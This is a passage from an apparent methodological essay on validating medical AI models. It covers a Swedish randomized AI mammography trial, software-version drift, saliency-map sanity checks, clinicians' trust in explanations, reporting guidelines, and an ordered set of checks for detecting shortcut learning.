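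These additions make the theory more sensible but less distinctive. If a model has to fit what scientists already know, its results alone don't justify it. Durán also doesn't say how to weigh the different grounds when they conflict.

Anyone who calls a model reliable also has to say where it is reliable. The rule based on the scanner mark is reliable at the first hospital but not at the second. Durán accepts that some models are only locally reliable, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.

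Even a justified belief in a prediction doesn't settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Two doctors may both trust the prediction, yet one gives antibiotics immediately while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021) that only randomized trials can reveal when an algorithm is leading doctors to overtreat.

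### The Swedish mammography trial

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, finds that among tasks in which AI flags findings for doctors, breast screening and colonoscopy have the strongest evidence of benefit. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A Swedish trial tested whether the AI system Transpara could take over some of this work and help radiologists with the rest.

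Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported or standard reading after staff had taken their mammograms (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of examinations. For scores of 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the images themselves. The radiologists still decided whom to recall for more tests. They were told to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of the women in that category.

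*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main results after two years of follow-up. The table combines them with the earlier counts from Hernström and colleagues and figures from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
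|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference in the share of cancers found (p = 0.031).

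The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but chance could easily explain a difference of 11 cases (p = 0.41). The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did so. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers acknowledged the trial was too small to show that AI was better on this measure.

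The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% in the share of cancers found at screening also needs careful interpretation, because this share can rise even if the AI prevents no interval cancers. If the AI had helped radiologists find 76 extra cancers that would all have stayed hidden for two years, the share would still have risen to 338 of 431, or 78%. In the trial, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden for at least two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and treating those would have been unnecessary.

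*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, interprets the types of cancer found as a sign of real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts also did not increase. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least abnormal under the microscope. Later screening rounds should help to show whether the AI mostly brings diagnoses forward. If it does, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find.

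### What randomization adds to held-out accuracy

Let $Y_i(1)$ be the outcome for woman $i$ if radiologists read her images with AI support, and $Y_i(0)$ her outcome under standard reading. Nobody can observe both. But random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y(1)-Y(0)\,],$$

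the average effect of using the tool. The image features that the tool relies on don't appear in this expression. If Transpara partly relied on some quirk of the Swedish scanners, the trial would still give a fair estimate of what its use achieved at those four sites.

Held-out accuracy depends on the labels of stored images, which depend on what doctors did at the time. If two radiologists overlooked a slow-growing cancer, its image may be labelled "healthy", and a model that detects the cancer is marked wrong. In the trial, a radiologist could recall the woman, and a biopsy could confirm the cancer.

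A trial's results also depend on how radiologists respond to the tool, since they might rely on it too much or ignore it. The Swedish team showed them the risk scores partly so that they would recall fewer healthy women when the score was low and miss fewer cancers when it was high. The gain in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the system. The software failed to analyze 342 women's images, and the researchers kept those women in the AI group, so the results also reflect technical failures.

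The same comparison works for predictions that change treatment, such as the pneumonia model's, because any harm from the new treatment shows up in the outcomes.

But randomization doesn't show which part of the package produced the gain. It could have come from the risk scores, the marks on the images or the instructions about recalls. The radiologists also knew which group's images they were reading, so they may have read more attentively with the AI.

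### New software, other scanners and other ways of working

The trial tested one AI system in one country for one round of screening, with one manufacturer's X-ray machines and mostly experienced radiologists. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which AI raised the number of cancers found by only 4% to 5%. They suggest that different software and a different division of work could explain the smaller increase.

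Software updates are a more immediate problem. The trial tested version 1.7 of Transpara, but version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before Gommers and colleagues published the main results. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions on 117,709 stored examinations from Norway.

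| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all cancers within two years | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Top score among 737 cancers found at screening | 642 | 689 |
| Top score among 200 interval cancers | 90 | 89 |
| Top score among 3,071 false alarms | 774 | 963 |

The update looks like an improvement overall. Both versions gave the top score to nearly the same number of interval cancers, but not always to the same ones. Version 2.1 gave it to 23 that had lacked it and no longer gave it to 24 others. Under the Swedish procedure, those 24 examinations would have had one reader instead of two.

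The same software version can produce different results in a new setting. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 10.1% of the Norwegian examinations and 7.2% of those in the Swedish trial, so under the same rule, two radiologists would have to read a larger share of the Norwegian examinations. The Norwegian women were aged 50 to 69, while the Swedish trial included women aged 40 to 80, and the scanners came from different manufacturers.

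A fixed model can also become inaccurate when the world changes. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that correctly associates one neighborhood with severe cancer because of a toxic factory. If the factory closes, the algorithm may go on overestimating the severity of cancers there, and some patients may have needless surgery.

Nobody can run a trial of 100,000 women for every software update. A reasonable compromise is to accept a new version if it does at least as well on stored images, then monitor cancers and false alarms in use. Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish research, also calls for continuous monitoring. But this compromise relies on held-out accuracy as evidence that the trial results apply to the current version. Knowing which features each version uses would strengthen that evidence, because researchers could check whether a new scanner alters those features. Outside researchers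 can't inspect Transpara's code because it is a commercial secret.

### Using a tool and explaining a disease

The trial supports using the tool in programs similar to the Swedish one, mainly because it saved so much work without an increase in false alarms or clear evidence of more missed cancers. It doesn't support any claim that a particular feature causes breast cancer, because the researchers randomly varied how radiologists read the images and did not alter the women's breast tissue.

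A detector can be good without finding the causes of a disease. The shadow on a mammogram is useful for diagnosis because the tumor produces it. Erasing the shadow from the image would change the diagnosis without helping the patient.

Suppose researchers examined the network's inner workings and found that it gave higher scores to images with a certain texture in healthy-looking tissue. To learn whether the texture causes cancer, they would have to change the tissue. They could randomly assign women to a placebo or a drug that removes the texture, then count the cancers in each group. Fewer cancers in the drug group would show that the drug prevents cancer, but the researchers would still have to rule out that it worked in some other way. The heart study came closer to this kind of evidence by silencing the genes themselves.

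## Which checks catch which faults

A randomized trial can reveal harm regardless of which features a model uses, but most teams will never run one. They depend on cheaper checks, none of which would have exposed every fault in the cases from medicine, biology and physics. Only the heart study used PCS, so most entries in the table's last column are judgments made after the fault was known.

| Case | Fault | Why held-out testing missed it | What exposed it | Would a PCS stability analysis have exposed it? |
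|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths | Asthma looked protective because it led to intensive care | The test patients had received the same care | Reading the learned rules | Unlikely, because resampling the records keeps the pattern |
| Sepsis scores | Many high scores came after doctors had begun to act | Evaluations counted the late scores | Counting only scores from before any sign of treatment | Possibly, if the analysts had varied the cutoff time |
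| Chest X-rays | Networks used traces of the hospital | Hospital and disease went together in the test images too | Outside images, separate scores by hospital, edited images | Only if the analysts had varied the hospital |
| Knee X-rays | Networks predicted diet, probably from traces of the clinic | The test images came from the same clinics | Choosing an outcome that a knee shouldn't reveal | Only if the analysts had left out whole clinics |
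| Tumor slides | Models for one mutation relied partly on its correlates | The correlates went with the mutation in the test patients too | Separate scores within groups, a grade-only baseline | Only if the analysts had varied the mix of those groups |
| Cancer microbes | Normalization turned empty counts into tags for the cancer type | The researchers had normalized the test samples too | Comparing raw and normalized counts | Partly: the shrimp virus would have dropped out without normalization, but accuracy might have stayed high |
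| Underspecified medical models | Equally accurate networks behaved differently on new inputs | Their test scores were nearly the same | Retraining with new random seeds and changing the inputs | Yes, if the analysts had also changed the inputs |
| Planetary orbits | A network forecast orbits without a general law of force | Many rules continue a familiar orbit correctly | Comparing its force predictions with the known law | Probably, because five samples gave five formulas |
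| Heart muscle genes | None found; a weak model pointed to genes that matter | A score of 55% nearly hid the finding | Silencing the genes in cells | The team used PCS to choose the genes |
| Breast screening | None found, but nobody outside the company knows what the tool relies on | Stored images can't show whether patients benefit | A randomized trial | No, because stable predictions don't establish benefit |

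PCS is best at catching faults that came from the analysts' choices, such as a normalization method or a random seed. It is worst at catching misleading patterns that were already present when the data were recorded. Test splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), and resamples contain them as well.

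Yu and Kumbier's reality checks also include comparison with existing knowledge. This would have caught the pneumonia fault, because a doctor who saw asthma lowering the predicted risk would have objected, but only if someone had looked at that part of the model. The fault would have been found by inspecting the model rather than by testing its stability.

### What the checks cost and what they miss

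External validation tests whether performance holds up when the place, time or equipment changes. It misses faults that depend on something both places share, such as a network's reliance on chest drains. Most of the effort goes into getting other people's data and labeling it consistently.

The size of the change on outside data can also mislead. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* (Jang, Yim and Lee, 2026) reviewed 110 studies of models that predict biomarkers from tumor slides. One model's AUROC for microsatellite instability fell from 0.931 to 0.779 on outside data, while another's rose from 0.86 to 0.98 on 47 outside slides. The second model had not improved, so those slides may have been easier or the result may have been luck.

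A stratified evaluation misses confounders that nobody recorded, and it needs enough cases in each group. Suppose a model had an AUROC of 0.70 for telling Raju and Bameta's 11 stable tumors with a BRAF mutation from the 375 without one. The margin of error would be about 0.18 either way, so the model could be nearly useless or good.

A simple baseline, such as a model given only age, sex or tumor grade, takes minutes to fit. But beating one is weak evidence that a model reasons correctly. The COVID-19 networks would easily have beaten a model based on age and sex, because the shortcuts in the images were much better predictors.

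Training another network to predict an implausible outcome tests whether the data contain traces that could support a false discovery. The team needs data on that outcome for the same patients, and the result doesn't show what the original model uses.

Masking and counterfactual inputs test more directly what a model uses, because the researcher changes part of the input and watches the output. But the researcher has to choose which part to change, and Sourget and colleagues observe that many techniques for finding bias look for a single, already known kind. Even a perfect edit can't show whether a model should use a feature. Deleting "asthma" from a patient's record would have raised the predicted risk of death, which would show that the model used asthma but not that it was wrong to use it.

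Comparing equally accurate models requires repeated training, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. But it doesn't require labels, so a hospital can measure how often the models disagree on its own new patients before anyone knows the diagnoses. When the models disagree about a patient, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also all agree on the same wrong diagnosis.

Experiments and trials give the strongest evidence, but only for the cells, software and sites tested. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) adds that trials are slow and expensive and often enroll unrepresentative patients. It suggests inspecting models first, so that researchers can discard the clinically implausible ones before testing on patients.

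### Saliency maps and random weights

Inspection means looking at how a model reaches its output. A person can inspect a small additive model by reading its curves. For a large network, researchers usually apply an explanation method after training, which in medical imaging is most commonly a saliency map.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, until no learned weights remained. They then compared the new maps with the original ones. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but the maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM didn't, so those last two methods can't help anyone find out what the trained network had learned.

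In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels and trained networks to memorize more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of the picture, such as most of a handwritten digit.

The formula behind some maps explains part of the problem. If $S$ is the network's score for a class and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, the gradient $\partial S/\partial x_i$ measures how much a small change to that pixel would change the score. Some methods multiply this by the pixel itself:

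$$E_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}.$$

A black pixel has $x_i=0$, so its value on the map is zero whatever the weights are. The map for a white digit on a black background is therefore digit-shaped even if the network is random. Adebayo and colleagues found that randomizing the weights scrambled the signs in such maps but left the object's outline, and a viewer would probably notice only the outline.

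A later study of chest X-rays reached a different result for Guided BackProp. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), a method passed if its maps of the same X-ray from the original and randomized networks were less alike than its maps of two randomly chosen patients. GradCAM, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM all passed. Whether a method passes therefore depends on the images and on where researchers set the threshold. Even a method that passes can highlight the wrong thing, because the check shows only that its maps change when the weights change.

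### A watermark on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Feature salience*. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. They trained networks on each version and tested every network on all three.

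The networks trained on the first version had learned the shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar images, 0.86 on images without watermarks and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. A saliency map that could detect shortcuts should therefore have highlighted the watermark much more for these networks than for the others.

None of the five methods distinguished networks that had learned to associate the watermark with dogs from networks that had not. Whether a test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the maps gave to that area, while whether the network had learned the association explained at most 3%. The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained on images without watermarks, and so did an edge-detection filter, which uses no network.

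The maps also failed on the unmarked images. If most dog images have the watermark, a network that relies on the shortcut also treats a missing watermark as evidence of a cat. But the maps gave the area where the watermark would have been about average importance.

A map can correctly highlight a watermark even when the network doesn't use it as a shortcut. A network trained on the second version may need to process the watermark to see the animal behind it. This use is legitimate, but the map looks the same as for a network that takes the shortcut. When Clark and colleagues recoded the images so that bright pixels had small values instead of large ones, the maps gave the watermark much less importance, as expected from methods that multiply by $x_i$.

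The networks were small and the mark was conspicuous, so the percentages may not carry over to medical images. The result still affects how to read the saliency maps in the COVID-19 study, which highlighted the letters that mark left and right. The maps alone would be poor evidence that the model relied on those letters, since printed letters have sharp edges.

Other kinds of explanation have had similar problems. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested saliency-type methods, methods that look for human concepts inside the network, and methods that find the most influential training images. All were ineffective at detecting shortcuts the user didn't already know about, especially ones that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, held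 that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposed a common measure for comparing them.

### False reassurance

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues warned that explanations of models in health care offer false hope. As Cinà and colleagues summarize the argument, explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general but not decide whether to trust it for one patient. If a map highlights the kidney, the doctor can't tell whether the network recognized the kidney or something else in the same pixels, and relies on intuition to decide. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* calls this an "illusion of interpretability" and says it is most dangerous when the highlighted area happens to match what a doctor expects.

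Cinà and colleagues acknowledge the risk but argue that it applies mostly to images. A pixel has no meaning on its own, but "glucose" or "body-mass index" in a patient's record does, so a doctor can judge whether a prediction should depend on it. The asthma rule in the pneumonia model supports their argument.

The reply depends on people rejecting a bad reason when they see it. A randomized survey of hospital clinicians in 13 American states tested this on cases of pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Healthcare Dive reports that an ordinary AI model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, a gain that could have been due to chance.

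According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations accurately showed that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had the information they needed but mostly didn't act on it.

A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The gain from adding the map wasn't statistically significant. In another study, 118 people who weren't medical experts preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of heat map and reported more trust and understanding. But greater trust is useful only if the model is trustworthy. The review rated only eight of its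 studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

People may also fail to see why an irrelevant feature matters. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 participants a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. It explained each judgment with five other images that it treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, the background had probably influenced the AI. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity is a bad sign, but they gave the AI an average of 55.0 points out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied. Forty participants showed no clear preference, 14 preferred the same background and five preferred variation.

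Müller and Klausing point out that similar explanations did help people detect bias in earlier experiments. In those experiments, the irrelevant feature usually stood alone, like a watermark on an X-ray, and people didn't have to infer it from what several scenes had in common.

### When an interpretation counts as evidence

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, agree that much current interpretation is only descriptive, but argue that it could become a way of testing models. For that, an interpretation must be falsifiable, hold up when researchers repeat the analysis or change the inputs, and predict behavior that nobody has yet observed.

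Their example is a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One unit becomes active before the model outputs a masculine word. The unit might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which wouldn't. Both interpretations fit the training text perfectly, but they predict different activity for a sentence about a female doctor, so testing the unit on such a sentence can show which is wrong.

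The same standard separates the saliency maps in the COVID-19 study from the test with swapped markers. The researchers interpreted the maps as showing that the network relied on the text markers. They made this interpretation testable by using it to predict that swapping the markers would change the diagnosis.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three conditions, and none meets all of them. Attention maps, which show how strongly a network weights each part of its input, meet none. Probes, such as the linear formulas that recovered the force of gravity from a network's internal values, are reproducible but perhaps not falsifiable or predictive. The ratings are the team's own judgment, and a single well-designed study could meet more of the conditions than its method usually does.

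Researchers also have to relate an interpretation to what they know about the subject. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "interpretability" for understanding how a model computes its output and "explainability" for relating that understanding to what scientists know. To find the asthma error, the pneumonia researchers had to read the rule and know enough medicine to doubt it.

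Some recent methods automate the search for what a model relies on. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, cut out the moments of a recording that most influenced a classifier, had AI models describe them, and had a language model look for recurring themes in the descriptions. On data where they controlled the misleading correlations, the method reliably found the shortcuts, including a classifier's reliance on laughter to detect applause. Nobody had to name laughter in advance, but a person still had to decide that it was the wrong reason.

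### Reporting guidelines and what reviewers find

Three recent guidelines are meant to help readers spot such faults. TRIPOD+AI (2024), a checklist for reporting clinical prediction models, includes items on how researchers divided the data, how the test data differ from the training data, and how well the model performs in key subgroups. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps reviewers judge the risk of bias in such studies, with separate questions about how researchers built a model and how they evaluated it. REFORMS (2024), which Kapoor and Narayanan helped to write, covers machine learning in all sciences. It deals with leakage most directly, with questions about whether the training and test data were separate, whether they contained duplicates or related cases, and whether every input was legitimate for the task. It also calls for evidence that the findings apply elsewhere and a description of the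 settings where researchers don't expect them to hold.

These are mainly disclosure requirements, so a team can follow TRIPOD+AI fully while reporting that it had no outside data. Researchers also usually think of demographic subgroups, such as those defined by age and sex, and a BRAF model could do equally well in all of them while recognizing little more than instability.

Jang and colleagues applied TRIPOD+AI and the original PROBAST to the 110 studies they reviewed. Few studies checked calibration or whether using the model would lead to better decisions, and many used old records from a single center. External testing varied by topic. About three in five of the studies that predicted instability list an external group of patients, but six of the eight that predicted mutational burden used only patients from TCGA. One of those six reported 99.7% accuracy.

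The highest AUROC for detecting BRAF mutations in bowel cancer from routinely stained slides was 0.987, but this result was also the least tested. It came from cross-validation on 435 patients at one center, while studies that drew on several sources mostly reported between 0.76 and 0.88. The gap doesn't prove a fault, because uniform slides from one center may be easier to classify.

The reviewers also recorded whether each study had kept all of a patient's images on the same side of the split, tested the model on data from other institutions, and included an explainability analysis, such as a heat map. Their list doesn't include whether the study scored the model within groups that share a related biomarker. A study could therefore satisfy every item on the list, and get credit for its heat map, while still having the fault that Dawood and colleagues found.

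### An order of checks for one data set

A team with a single data set can still check for many faults. It makes sense to start with easy checks for faults that would invalidate the other results.

1. Find out how each value entered the data and whether it would exist when someone uses the model. Set aside a final test set, with all of each patient's records on one side of the split, and estimate every processing step from the training data alone. Compare the raw and processed values of the most important features.
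2. Fit simple baselines, including one that uses only the hospital, scanner and date.
3. If the data come from several hospitals, scanners or years, train on some and test on the others.
4. Score the model within groups that share a suspected confounder, and on cases where a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.
5. Retrain the model with different random seeds and compare the predictions, on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones.
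6. Look for shortcuts nobody suspected, using implausible outcomes, masking and inspection. Treat anything that turns up as a prediction, and test it by editing the input.
7. Score the final model once on the test set from step 1.

Step 4 is more powerful than it may look. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, starts with a comparison that works equally well for the scanner mark. Among healthy patients, it compares how often the model predicts disease with and without the mark:

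$$r_{\text{present}}=P(\hat y=\text{sick}\mid\text{healthy, mark}),\qquad r_{\text{absent}}=P(\hat y=\text{sick}\mid\text{healthy, no mark}).$$

At the first hospital, 25 healthy patients had the mark and 475 didn't. The mark rule calls all 25 sick and none of the 475. If the tissue rule's mistakes are unrelated to the mark, it calls about 10% of each group sick. The mark rule had the higher overall accuracy, but comparing error rates in these two groups reveals its fault without data from a second hospital.

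Partial reliance is harder to detect with so few patients. If a model called 20% of the marked patients sick and 10% of the others, the difference would just miss the usual 5% significance threshold. A difference can also arise without any reliance on the mark, since healthy patients at a specialist clinic may look sicker than those at a screening service. *UNMASK* therefore follows the comparison with a test on counterfactual inputs, which for the scanner would mean erasing the mark.

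For step 6, *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a search that needs only ordinary labels and a held-out set. The search breaks the network's internal activity into recurring visual concepts, then examines the images the network got wrong. A concept is suspicious if strengthening it would correct missed cases and weakening it would correct false alarms. For example, if the network called a healthy patient sick because of the mark, weakening its response to the mark would fix the error.

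Both methods depend on cases where the shortcut fails. In the first COVID-19 collection, the source of an image always predicted its label correctly, so no analysis of those images could fully separate signs of the disease from signs of the source. A team with such data therefore can't even claim that its model detects the disease.

With better data, a team that completes all seven steps can claim that the model predicts well for similar patients from the same source, and that it found no serious reliance on the shortcuts it tested. It can't claim that the model will work at another hospital, however many times it resamples its own patients. It can't rule out a shortcut that it neither thought to look for nor found in its search. It also can't claim that any feature causes the disease, or that patients will do better if doctors use the model.
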